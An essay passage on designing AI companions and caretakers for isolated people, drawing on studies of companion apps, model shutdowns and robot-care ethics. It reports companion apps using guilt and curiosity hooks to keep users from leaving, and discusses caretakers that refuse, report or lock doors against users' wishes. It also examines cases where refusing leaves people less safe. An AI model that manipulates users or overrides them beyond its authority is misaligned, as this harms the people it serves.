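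Steering may work best as preparation for a difficult conversation. In another of Dunn's studies, people thought of a conversation they needed to have, and the half who practised it with an AI system were more likely to go on and have it. A crew member could likewise practise before raising a grievance with the commander.

But a companion that always tells people to talk to someone else would fail the person who most needs it. If a man says at three in the morning that he feels unbearably alone, and a storm has cut off the radio, suggesting that he talk to a friend is useless and may feel like mockery. Repeating such suggestions could also teach him to hide his loneliness to avoid the lecture.

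When nobody else is reachable, the companion should stay and talk for as long as the person likes. When a crewmate is awake or a message from home is waiting, it should mention this once and leave the choice to the person. Such a companion is harder to build than one that follows a single rule, because it needs the radio and shift schedules. But a caretaker that runs a station's equipment will often have this information already.

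### What happens at goodbye

A companion chatbot should let people leave, however warm it is. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested how six popular companion apps responded to farewells. They used another AI model to write the user's side of a short conversation, then sent a goodbye, collecting 200 responses from each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each response tried to keep the user there by emotional means, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at a secret.

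| App | Manipulative responses to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app. With all six apps included, the figure is 31.2%. Flourish shows that a companion can hold a conversation without these tactics.

The tactics worked when the researchers tried them on people. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People stayed another 16 seconds on average after the polite farewell, and 98 seconds when the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them. The latter group stayed out of curiosity. Some of the other tactics drew angry replies, and the researchers found no sign that people stayed for enjoyment. They also read 250 of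 the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to go.

Guilt did not explain why people stayed either, but they had known the companion for only 15 minutes. People might feel guilty about leaving a companion they have had for ten months. De Freitas thinks such appeals exploit the urge to look after others, and predicts that they will work better on people who are more attached. He also says older people who have lost family or pets may be more vulnerable. Hyodol, the Korean doll, makes such an appeal whenever its owner comes home, telling her it waited for her all day.

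A more honest way to make a person feel needed would be to give them a real responsibility, such as tending a tray of seedlings or helping a schoolchild with a project about the Antarctic. The companion can remind the person to water the seedlings without claiming to have been lonely.

An AI caretaker should answer "goodnight" with "goodnight". If it has a good reason to delay someone, it should give the whole reason at once: "Goodnight. The heater filter needs changing before noon tomorrow." If it said only that there was something else, the person would have to stay to find out what. People who learned to ignore such hints might also ignore one that mattered.

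### Letters home and the return

A companion can use its memory to support human relationships. If a woman's brother asked about her knee in his last message, the companion can remind her of his question when she mentions the knee, and offer to record a reply. It shouldn't write the reply for her, because her brother wants to hear from her. When she has a story to tell, the companion can also suggest that she tell her brother first.

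The caretaker can check in a similar way whether the companion is crowding out human contact. It could compare, month by month, how many messages someone sends home, how many shared meals they attend and how long they talk to the companion. If companion time rises while the other two fall, the caretaker should show the person the figures and ask what they make of them, but should not send the figures to the operator. Fewer messages home may have another explanation, such as a quarrel at home or an uneventful month.

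The companion could gradually withdraw before a person returns to ordinary life. None of these trials tested tapering, so the evidence for it is indirect. In Kirk's trial, most of the rise in sadness at parting came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. A gradual ending would give them more time to adjust than a sudden one.

If a winter-over ends in November, the companion might stop initiating personal conversations in September but still respond when the person starts one. In October, it could help the person contact the friends they will see first and plan visits for the first weeks back. After the return, it could remain available for some months but let the person start each conversation. On the way back from Mars, the communication delay shrinks as the ship approaches Earth, so exchanges with family would become quicker as the companion withdrew. Alarms and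 health checks would continue throughout.

The person should agree to the plan before departure and be able to slow it down. The last weeks of a mission can be stressful, and taking away a source of comfort then could do more harm than an abrupt ending at home. Many people may not need a plan, since 78% of the Replika users who answered the follow-up survey had simply stopped using it. Somebody who spends two hours every night with a companion and dreads losing it is more likely to need one.

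A housebound older person may have no return to social life to prepare for. Gradually reducing her access to the companion chatbot would only leave her with less company, unless her circumstances had changed, for example because a daughter had moved nearby.

### Rules that assume other people are nearby

Lawmakers and developers have begun to write rules about emotional reliance on AI. They had ordinary users in mind, but some of the rules could apply to a pensioner at home, and an operator might adopt them for a remote station.

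New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires them to remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours during a long one, that they are not talking to a human. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the companion must refer them to a crisis service. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a crisis protocol. As signed in October 2025, it requires a break reminder every three hours only for users the operator knows are children.

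China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft would require services to tell users to pause after two hours of continuous use, intervene when they detect signs of addiction, and let users leave without obstruction. Services would also have to help older users name an emergency contact. The draft would forbid services from imitating an older user's relatives, which could be a problem for a doll that plays a grandchild.

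The unobstructed exit suits an isolated person as well as anybody. Other rules work less well:

| Rule | What it takes for granted | What happens at a remote station |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the companion isn't human | The user might forget or be misled | He knows, and hears it again every three hours |
| Break after two hours | There is something better to do | He stops talking and sits in silence |
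| Referral to a crisis line | He can make a live call | The line is down, or the reply takes 44 minutes |
| Emergency contact | The contact can send help | His sister learns of the danger and can do nothing |

Break reminders are also poor protection against crowding out. Somebody who skipped dinner with the crew to spend an hour and 55 minutes with a companion every evening, or about 700 hours a year, would never see China's two-hour reminder. But the reminder would interrupt a person who had nobody to eat with and left the companion talking while he cooked. A reminder about something specific, such as sleep, exercise or an unanswered letter, would be more useful in both cases.

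The crisis rules matter most, because somebody who is suicidal and alone is in more danger than somebody with neighbours. A caretaker for a Mars crew needs a crisis plan that works despite the communication delay with Earth. It might wake a crewmate whom the person has chosen in advance, send an urgent message to the flight doctor, and keep talking to the person. For someone entirely alone, the companion may be the only one who can respond in the first hour, so a rule that made it give a phone number and end the conversation would be dangerous. New York's and California's laws don't require this, but a cautious company might design it that way.

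The developers' own rules are more flexible. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The section discourages the models from contributing to isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It also allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

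A model can follow either document without giving advice that nobody could act on. But "other sources of support" means something different when the nearest person is 600 kilometres away, and the result of the reflection test depends on when the person reflects. A man may be glad of his companion chatbot in July but regret in December that he wrote so little to his wife. Before he leaves, he can decide how often he wants to write and ask the chatbot to tell him when he falls behind.

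## When a companion is changed or shut down

A person can plan how to use a companion and how to give it up, but the operator or software supplier may change it or switch it off first. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The platforms included companion apps, therapy chatbots, a children's robot and general assistants such as ChatGPT. Applying the findings to an isolated person is again an inference.

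Do and colleagues distinguish six types of disruption by what changes:

| Type | Example | Events |
|---|---|---|
| The companion or the whole service disappears | Soulmate closed with about a week's notice | 11 |
| People can talk less, or the service keeps less | Chai showed some users only their last 14 days of chats | 7 |
| The service restricts what people can talk about | Character.AI limited romantic conversations for teenagers | 5 |
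| The companion runs on a different model | Character.AI users found familiar characters repetitive after an update | 4 |
| One way of reaching the companion disappears | SpicyChat's iPhone app stopped working, but its website remained | 2 |
| A feature disappears | Replika removed erotic role-play | 1 |

Fifteen of the events had a safety or legal reason, 11 a commercial or organisational one, and 5 came from ordinary product development. (One event had two reasons.)

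Two researchers also scored each event as high or low on four risks, using only evidence available by the time the change took effect. One of these risks, relational discontinuity, is high when a change removes or severely restricts something people relied on to keep up the relationship. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. The update scored low on this risk because people could still use the same model in the same ways. The later withdrawal of GPT-4o scored high.

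Population vulnerability is high when a change directly affects a group such as children or people with a mental illness. Communication deficit is high when people don't learn beforehand what will change and when. Transition-support deficit is high when they get no practical help, such as a copy of their conversations, temporary access to the old version or a refund. An apology doesn't count as practical help. Of the 30 events, 22 were high in relational discontinuity, 9 in population vulnerability, 20 in communication deficit and 22 in transition-support deficit.

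### Reddit before and after a disruption

Do and colleagues found a clear start date and enough Reddit discussion for 19 of the events. They gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software to classify each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thinking, and a word list to measure the emotional tone of any language typical of grief.

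The researchers did the same for forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which the disruptions didn't affect. If anxiety rose there too, the companion's users were probably reacting to something else. The statistical model can be summarised as:

expected level = usual level + existing trend + changes in the control forums + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

The jump is the part that matters most here:

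| Measure | Average jump | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Odds up 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | Odds up 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | Odds up 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Emotional intensity of grief language | Up 0.23 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.58 |

These changes are small in absolute terms. If 20 posts in every 1,000 had shown signs of suicidal thinking, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 22. The last two intervals also include no change. Loneliness and depression showed no clear average jump.

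The effects behind these averages varied widely between events. After disruptions with high relational discontinuity, the odds of suicidal expression jumped a further 46% and the odds of loneliness a further 35%. Where companies gave no practical help, the odds of loneliness jumped a further 49%, but that difference then shrank by nearly 4% a day, a rate at which it would disappear in about ten days. Neither poor communication nor a vulnerable population had a clear immediate effect, but 19 events are few for estimating the effects of four risk factors at once.

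A rise in distressed posts also doesn't prove that people felt worse. The software looks for words and short phrases, so it could classify "they killed her" as something more alarming than a complaint about an app. The people who post may change too. When Replika removed erotic role-play, posts in its forums rose from about 93 to 374 a day (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). If upset users start posting and contented ones don't, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody's mood has changed. Do and colleagues also left out most changes that hadn't already provoked complaints, so their averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update.

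### Replika, Moxie and GPT-4o

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning its users. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". Forum moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues found that the share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

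To test how much an offer to go back helps, the same team asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. If the update made their companion cold, they rated how much they would mourn at 50.6 out of 100, or 39.0 if they could go back to the old version. If the update changed nothing, the rating was 8.5, but it rose to 16.2 when they heard they could go back, perhaps because the offer made them suspicious. Being able to go back seems to reduce the loss but not remove it, though people may feel differently about a real update than they expect.

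Moxie was a robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Gizmodo's *Moxie’s $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die* reports that it needed a constant connection to servers run by its maker, Embodied, which ran out of money when a funding round fell through. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) describes videos of children sobbing and pleading for somebody to save their friend. Some parents offered to pay much higher fees, and a few apparently proposed buying the company, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*.

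Embodied announced the shutdown in advance and released software meant to preserve the robot's basic functions, so Do and colleagues scored it low for deficits in both communication and support. A score of high or low can't show whether the help was enough. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) are much more critical. They found no structured preparation for the robot's last days, which left parents to handle both the technical work and the children's grief.

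OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model after protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user whose companion was called Rui and who felt that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone.

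Some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the campaign, written between August 2025 and March 2026. In October, supporters were asking OpenAI to publish the trained model so that they could preserve it, the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported. OpenAI had continued to offer GPT-4o to software developers, but that service also ends in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

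### Advance notice

In *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 26 people talked to an AI companion that then ended the interaction, either suddenly or after a warning. Those who got the warning felt less loss, and especially less sadness. The effect was large, with the warning accounting for about a quarter of the variation in people's sense of loss after statistical adjustment. Strongly attached people seemed to benefit most, but dividing 26 people by both attachment and warning leaves only six or seven in each group. The participants had also formed their attachment during an experiment, rather than over ten months alone.

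The Reddit results don't contradict this finding, because Do and colleagues gave each disruption a single start date and so couldn't separate people's reaction to the announcement from their reaction to the change.

Advance notice of a shutdown does little for a user who doesn't prepare for it. China's final rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026, and at least two large platforms deleted companions that users had created. *My AI Lover Disappeared This Summer* (Jiang, 2026) describes a restaurant owner who knew the date but had been too busy to think about saying goodbye. That evening she asked her companion what he wanted for dinner, and he chose her beef stew. She told him to wait for her to come home, then saw a message that the companion no longer existed. She had told nobody about him, so a study of forum posts would also miss a loss like hers.

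### An update on day 300

Suppose a man is alone at a weather station, on day 300 of a 400-day stay. His operator installs an update that makes the caretaker faster but leaves it unable to read its old memories. That evening he mentions that the fox is back, and the caretaker doesn't know which fox he means.

*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) describes a similar loss by a woman who had talked to a Replika companion for six months when a faulty update took away its memory and character. The man at the station would also lose practical help. The caretaker has forgotten how he slept and moved between days 30 and 90, so it can't tell whether he is getting worse. It has also forgotten whether he wanted to hear bad news about his father.

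Do and colleagues' four risks can be used to compare three ways of handling the update:

| Risk | As planned | Two weeks' notice only | Notice, working memory and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | High | High | Low |
| Population vulnerability | High | High | High |
| Communication deficit | High | Low | Low |
| Transition-support deficit | High | High | Low |

The vulnerability score is debatable, because Do and colleagues reserve a high score for groups that somebody can identify as vulnerable before the change, and a healthy adult wouldn't normally qualify. But this operator knows exactly how isolated he is. Neither an announcement nor software can lower the score before the plane arrives.

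The new version of the companion has to be able to use the old one's memories. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese users who saved their conversations and tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere. The saved records did not necessarily bring back shared memories or a familiar way of talking. If the operator gave the man only a file of old conversations, he could read about the fox, but relational discontinuity would still be high.

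The Reddit results suggest that memory and rollback matter more than a better announcement. By those estimates, the odds that a post expresses loneliness are initially about twice as high after a disruption high on both discontinuity and support deficit as after one low on both (1.35 × 1.49 ≈ 2.0). This compares forums, so it can't be used to predict how lonely one man will be.

The rollback can help him only if the old version is stored at the station, where he can restore it without waiting for anyone's permission. The restored version must also keep what he has told the new version since the update, or going back would erase another set of memories. If the rollback fails, the operator should tell him so. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck in repeated attempts to fix their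 companion.

### The operator's duties

An operator should avoid changing a caretaker's character during a stay if possible, even to improve it. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people imagined that their companion had become better at understanding them. Their mourning score was 21.4, compared with 13.9 when nothing changed. The difference is modest, and a person who asks for an improvement should be able to have it. Otherwise the new version can wait until they are home.

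Keeping that promise requires control of the software. OpenAI released the first version of GPT-4o in May 2024 and planned to end developers' access to it in October 2026. That is 29 months, and a Mars crew would be away for nearly three years. An operator that rents a model therefore needs either a copy it can run itself or a contract that outlasts the mission. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies almost never completely delete the models they retire, so the old model will usually still exist.

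When a change is unavoidable, the operator should explain what will change, when and why, early enough for the person to prepare. No study has established how long that takes. Two weeks seems a reasonable minimum for somebody alone, who may want to check what the caretaker remembers and arrange extra messages from home.

A caretaker can also break down. Heating, air and alarms should run on separate equipment so that they keep working if it does. A second computer could hold a daily copy of its memory and a simpler companion, which should introduce itself as the backup and not imitate the one that failed. If both fail, the person needs printed instructions and, where the radio allows it, more frequent contact with people. An occasional practice day with the caretaker off would show what the person can't do without it. Before the stay begins, a company that might go bankrupt, as Embodied did,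 should set aside the money and software needed to finish it.

If the operator of an older woman's companion robot must end the service, it can send someone to sit with her that day and keep visiting, which isn't possible at a polar station in winter.

Every ending needs to be planned with the person, in addition to any gradual withdrawal before they return home. The person should decide whether to take the caretaker's memories home, leave them with the operator or have them deleted, and whether they want a farewell. When the makers of the home robot Jibo turned off its servers, it thanked its owners for having it around and performed a last dance, according to *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020). Some people would treasure such a farewell, but others would find it unbearable. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that people associated even an industrial robot's shutdown movement with death, so a caretaker's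 farewell should be brief, without any show of suffering.

### When a fix cannot wait

Some faults are too dangerous to leave in place for two weeks. If the operator discovers on day 300 that the caretaker recommends the wrong dose of a painkiller, it should immediately stop the caretaker from giving that advice. The operator also can't always wait for the person's consent, because people may defend a companion that is bad for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who treats the attachment behind the GPT-4o campaign as a safety concern in itself.

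An urgent fix can often be narrow. To prevent a wrong dose, the operator can switch off advice about medicines without changing the caretaker's memory or manner. The operator can explain the fix when it sends it, and a doctor can answer questions about medicines until the advice is safe again.

Sometimes the caretaker's manner is the danger, for example if it starts agreeing with a lonely man that nobody at home cares about him. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI fixed this by withdrawing it within days, which also restored the version people knew. That is another reason to keep the old version at the station. If no earlier version is safe, the operator should preserve the memory, tell the man that the caretaker will sound different and why, and ask somebody he knows to contact him the same day.

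OpenAI's later approach would suit an isolated person badly. Wu describes how, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. The other model may well handle a crisis better, but the switch would replace a familiar voice just when he was most distressed. If the other model is safer, the caretaker should use it from the first day, so that he already knows it when he needs it.

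An operator could call almost any change urgent to avoid giving notice. As a rough test, if the operator would be willing to leave the fault in place over a weekend, it has time to tell the person first.

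## Requests that give up safety for wellbeing

An operator may change a caretaker to make it safer, whatever the isolated person wants. The person may also ask for changes that make life less safe, and may have a good reason. A woman alone at a weather station wants her caretaker to silence a gas alarm that wakes her with false warnings several nights a week. A man in a polar crew wants to walk outside by himself for an hour. An astronaut wants no monitoring at night, and her crewmate wants to skip today's exercise. An 81-year-old man living alone asks his medicine dispenser for more sleeping pills than his doctor prescribed.

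### Advising, declining, reporting and preventing

A caretaker that doesn't simply agree can do four things. It can advise the man against his walk because the wind is rising. It can decline to help, for instance by refusing to plan his route. It can report his plan to the station leader. Or it can prevent him from going by keeping the door locked.

He remains free to go unless the caretaker stops him, even if it advises him, declines to help, or files a report. Without its help, the trip may be inconvenient or more dangerous. If it files a report, he loses some privacy and perhaps his place on the next expedition.

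Declining to help someone leave becomes confinement when the caretaker controls the only door. A taxi driver who won't take a drunk man to the harbour hasn't imprisoned him, because he can walk or find another taxi. A resident whose station door opens only on the caretaker's command has no other way out. The caretaker may also be wrong, because a wind gauge is broken or because it has misread the resident's mood. The resident could ignore bad advice but couldn't get past a locked door, which could kill him in a fire. Nobody nearby can overrule the system, and on Mars an appeal to Earth could take 44 minutes.

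The door should therefore have a handle that works from the inside without the caretaker. A spacecraft's airlock is an exception, since opening both of its doors at once could kill everybody on board. A mechanical lock that prevents this is easy to justify because it protects other people and doesn't depend on a software assessment of anyone's state of mind.

A locked medicine dispenser also restricts the old man, but it is easier to defend than a locked door because he can still move around, ring his doctor and take his usual dose. An overdose may be irreversible, and pharmacies limit how much of such drugs anyone can get.

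### Whose judgement should prevail?

Operators have a serious argument for putting safety first. A space agency is responsible for the whole crew, and its accident records contain lessons that no crew member could have learned alone. Someone who has slept badly for a week may be a poor judge of the risks of a month without an alarm. A firm rule also spares people from having to argue about safety in the middle of the night.

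Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models similarly ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Under such a code, a caretaker with no authority over the gas alarm would leave it on, even if it had been asked to help the woman sleep and could find no other way to do so. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who should have authority over the alarm.

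People with disabilities have long lived under rules that put safety first. Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses the standard term of the time), reported on services for people with intellectual disabilities in Sweden and Denmark. One Stockholm club required people to learn to find their own way to its rooms in the city centre before they could become full members. It also expected them to get home alone after a trip to an unfamiliar district. In a workshop in Örebro, a 19-year-old man with Down's syndrome worked at a punch press that could have crushed his hand. Perske argued that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety", and that overprotection smothers people and stops them developing.

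Perske wanted people to have a "fair and prudent" share of risk, which mostly meant the risks that others around them accepted. At a polar station, a caretaker could apply this by asking whether trained staff normally walk alone. If they do, it needs a better reason than a low mood score to stop one of them. But Perske gave examples without accident rates, so we can't tell from the article how much harm the freer approach caused. On one kind of outing, the leaders of the Swedish clubs might pretend to be "called away" so that members had to manage without them. If a caretaker faked a breakdown to build somebody's confidence, people would find it hard to believe its warnings about a real one.

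Meadours and Gaventa, in *Dignity of Risk*, later described the right to be in risky situations as a foundation of self-determination, partly because people learn from their mistakes. The argument about learning is weaker for an isolated person, who may not survive the mistake. But the dignity of making one's own decisions matters just as much for that person, and perhaps more, since the operator has already decided so much else.

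Advocates of a third approach, supported decision-making, ask what help a person needs to decide. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to give disabled people access to such support. Similarly, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. An unwise decision is also not enough to prove incapacity under the Act.

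A caretaker could provide much of this help. It could show the man how the wind is likely to change over the next hour, tell him what happened to others who walked alone, and ask what he would do if he lost sight of the station. But whoever selects the facts can steer his decision. Bowers warns in *Concerns of Mental Health Amongst the Stars* that an algorithm's apparent authority may influence astronauts' judgement. An isolated person also has few people to consult, so the caretaker should make the raw readings available and pass his questions on to a doctor or friend whenever there is time.

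### Sorell and Draper's ranking, and its critics

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, list six values for a home robot to promote: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argue that when these conflict, autonomy should normally come first. If an older woman would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walker, the robot shouldn't stop her getting up, and she should be able to turn off its reminders. They reason that people allow a middle-aged woman to take such risks, and that age alone is not a reason to treat an older woman differently.

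Sorell and Draper make an exception to respecting a person's wishes when the result would be major harm. They discuss an example from Sharkey and Sharkey's *Granny and the robots*, which lists loss of control and loss of personal liberty among six ethical concerns about robot care. In the example, a person orders a lifting robot to drop them from a high balcony. Sorell and Draper argue that the robot should refuse even if the wish is rational, because it would not normally be able to tell whether the wish was rational.

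Sorell and Draper also show how a machine can act quickly without taking over. When a flood sensor goes off, a smart home can cut the water supply and then ask the resident what to do next. The water can come back on in a moment, so acting first barely inconveniences the resident. A caretaker could likewise respond to a gas leak by shutting a valve and then waking the person to explain, provided she has another source of heat.

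One objection is that this ranking is too individualistic, because an older man who takes risks and breaks a hip also changes the life of the daughter who looks after him. Sorell and Draper reply that they have in mind people with only moderate disabilities, and that carers who want a veto should usually have to justify it. This reply is fairly convincing for such a person at home, but much less so for a polar crew, whose members may have to search for a missing colleague in a storm and then do his work until spring.

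The definition of major harm also has to depend on where the person is. Sorell and Draper point out that a fall that is minor at age 45 may be serious at 90. Similarly, a broken ankle that is a nuisance near a hospital may be fatal two kilometres from a hut at minus 40 degrees. But if operators counted every such possibility as major harm, an isolated person would have no autonomy left. Operators need to consider how likely an injury is as well as how bad it would be.

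### Do people want a robot to overrule them?

In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* (2016), Bedaf, Draper and colleagues put a less dramatic case to 122 people in the Netherlands, Britain and France, with separate discussion groups for older people, informal carers and professionals. Marie, who is 78, has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved around, but she is afraid of falling and sends a robot to fetch her drinks. The groups discussed whether the robot should refuse so that she has to walk.

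Most of the older participants said the robot's user should stay in control, even if others disapproved of her decision. Informal carers largely agreed, but made an exception for users with cognitive impairments. Some professionals wanted the robot to overrule its user when safety was at stake. But some of the older participants thought anyone who had agreed to have the robot ought to cooperate with it.

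In another scenario, the same groups considered a man who often fell and didn't want the robot to alert anyone. Most participants, evidently including some who had defended Marie's right to sit still, wanted it to call for help anyway. They would let him choose, within narrow limits, how long it waited for him to get up.

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, tested such judgements in an experiment. They randomly assigned 524 people, mostly in Brazil and Portugal, to read about either a nurse or a nursing robot whose mentally competent patient refuses an unpleasant medicine. The nurse or robot either respects the refusal or tells the patient that she will have to take it. Participants gave their ratings on seven-point scales:

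| Average rating | Respects the refusal | Insists on the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People found it more acceptable for either a nurse or a robot to respect the refusal than to insist, but they rated the one that insisted as slightly more competent and trustworthy. An operator that judged caretakers by how competent they seemed could therefore favor one that overrides people.

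In the earlier experiments that Soares and colleagues adapted, the nurse or robot went further and forced the medicine on the patient, which participants judged less acceptable from a robot than from a human. Comparing the two sets of experiments suggests that people may tolerate firm words from a machine but not force. Participants also held the robot less responsible than the nurse for its decision (3.30 against 4.44 in the newer study), which is a good reason for the operator to name a person who is responsible for each refusal.

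Ownership of the robot seems to matter too. When Robohub, a robotics website, polled its readers about a robot asked to go against a doctor's orders, their answers depended on who owned the robot. But when asked directly whether ownership should matter, they split evenly.

None of these participants was isolated, and most were judging somebody else's robot. The studies suggest people broadly favour a person's right to refuse, but they can't show what a woman would want from a caretaker after five months alone.

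### Seven questions

A caretaker could work through a request in this order:

1. **Who bears the risk?** A person may accept a danger to herself, but not on behalf of a crewmate asleep in the next bunk. Rescuers count as well.
2. **Can anyone undo the harm?** One missed exercise session is easy to make up. A night lost in the snow may not be.
3. **Does the person have decision-making capacity now?** She should be able to explain what could go wrong and why she still wants to go ahead.
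4. **Is the wish stable over days?** For anything dangerous and lasting, the caretaker can ask again after a night's sleep. It should say when it will ask, so that waiting doesn't become a polite refusal.
5. **Is there another way to meet the need?** Someone who wants the bedroom camera off may want privacy, and might be happy with a bed sensor that records no pictures or sound.
6. **Who has authority?** The person decides about her own leisure, a doctor about prescription drugs, and a commander about protection that the crew shares.
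7. **What will refusal lead the person to hide?** Marie, in the focus-group scenario, tells her nurse that she is moving around more when she isn't. A man who expects a refusal may slip out without telling anyone his route.

The order matters because the first two questions can make the third unnecessary. If the harm would be small, reversible and confined to the person who asks, as with skipping a treadmill session, the caretaker should agree without making them prove that they are of sound mind.

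When a person's capacity to decide matters, isolation makes it difficult to judge. The caretaker can't treat the request itself as proof of incapacity, because that would rule out every risky choice. It needs other evidence, such as confusion, a sudden change in speech, or carbon monoxide in the air. A consistent wish can also be unsound, since someone who has been depressed for months may ask for the same thing every day.

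Suppose the woman with the gas alarm has slept so badly that she can't weigh the danger of turning it off. If the caretaker only refuses, she will be even less able to decide tomorrow. The caretaker should first find a safe way to help her sleep well for two or three nights, then discuss the alarm again.

Authority also depends on how quickly somebody has to decide. On a Mars mission, a doctor on Earth can decide about sleeping pills because the answer can wait 45 minutes, but the commander has to decide whether to cut short a spacewalk. Crews also seem to accept stricter limits on some systems than on others. In Anderson's survey of NASA staff and simulation crews, respondents would tolerate only minimal risk when AI was involved in life support or navigation, but more for scientific experiments.

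The answers might work out as follows for four of the five requests:

| Request | What matters most | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| An hour's walk alone | He could die, and others would have to search for him | Advise; agree on a route, a radio and a time to be back; tell the station leader |
| No monitoring at night | The risk is mostly hers, and she can restart monitoring | Agree; keep the fire and air alarms, and put a call button by the bed |
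| No exercise today | One missed session does little harm | Agree; discuss it if it becomes a habit |
| More sleeping pills | An overdose may be irreversible, and he might sleep through an alarm | Decline; contact his doctor with him, and look for what is keeping him awake |

The astronaut's request not to be watched while she sleeps deserves more sympathy than an operator might give it. If the operator insists on watching, she may take off her wristband at night and stop mentioning her bad dreams. The operator might learn more about her during the rest of the day if it agrees to leave her alone for those eight hours.

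### The gas alarm in numbers

The remaining request is the gas alarm. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how to compare the options.

The woman has 90 nights left at her station. A real leak occurs on 1 night in 10,000, and half of all unnoticed leaks are fatal. As installed, the alarm catches every leak. If she silences it for the rest of her stay, the added risk of death is:

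90 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 0.0045, or 0.45%

That is about 1 in 220, which is a lot to pay for quiet nights. But the station also has a wrist alarm that vibrates only when two gas sensors agree. It ends the false warnings almost completely and misses 2% of real leaks. Using it in place of the loud alarm adds:

0.45% × 0.02 = 0.009%

This is about 1 in 11,000, or one-fiftieth of the risk of silence.

The calculation so far leaves out the safety risk of the sleep she loses to the noise. On Mars-500, a man with insomnia accounted for most of his crew's lapses of attention. Suppose she climbs an icy mast every day to clear the instruments, and her daily risk of a fatal mistake is 1 in 100,000 when she is rested and 3 in 100,000 when she is tired. Being tired for 90 days would add 0.18 percentage points to her total risk of a fatal mistake.

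She may also stop responding to the alarm. If it gives a false warning on three nights in ten, only about one warning in 3,000 is real, and she has good reason to pull the pillow over her head. The table includes a case in which she ignores half of the warnings:

| Option | Added risk from leaks | Added risk from tiredness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud alarm, always checked | 0% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
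| Loud alarm, ignored half the time | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.41% |
| No alarm | 0.45% | 0% | 0.45% |
| Wrist alarm | 0.009% | 0% | 0.009% |

A caretaker that refused her request and left the loud alarm on, even to put safety first, would leave her both less safe and less comfortable than she would be with the wrist alarm. If she ignores half the loud alarm's warnings, she is almost as likely to die as she would be with no alarm at all. The loud alarm would be safer than the wrist alarm only if she checked every warning and lost sleep added less than one in a million to her daily risk.

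The ranking stays the same even if the guess about how often leaks happen is badly wrong. If leaks were ten times as common, the wrist alarm would add about 0.09%, still half the risk from staying tired, while silence would add more than 4%. The result depends much more on how well the wrist alarm works. If it missed half of all leaks, it would add about 0.23% and be worse than a loud alarm that she always checked. She and the caretaker should test it before relying on it, including while she is asleep.

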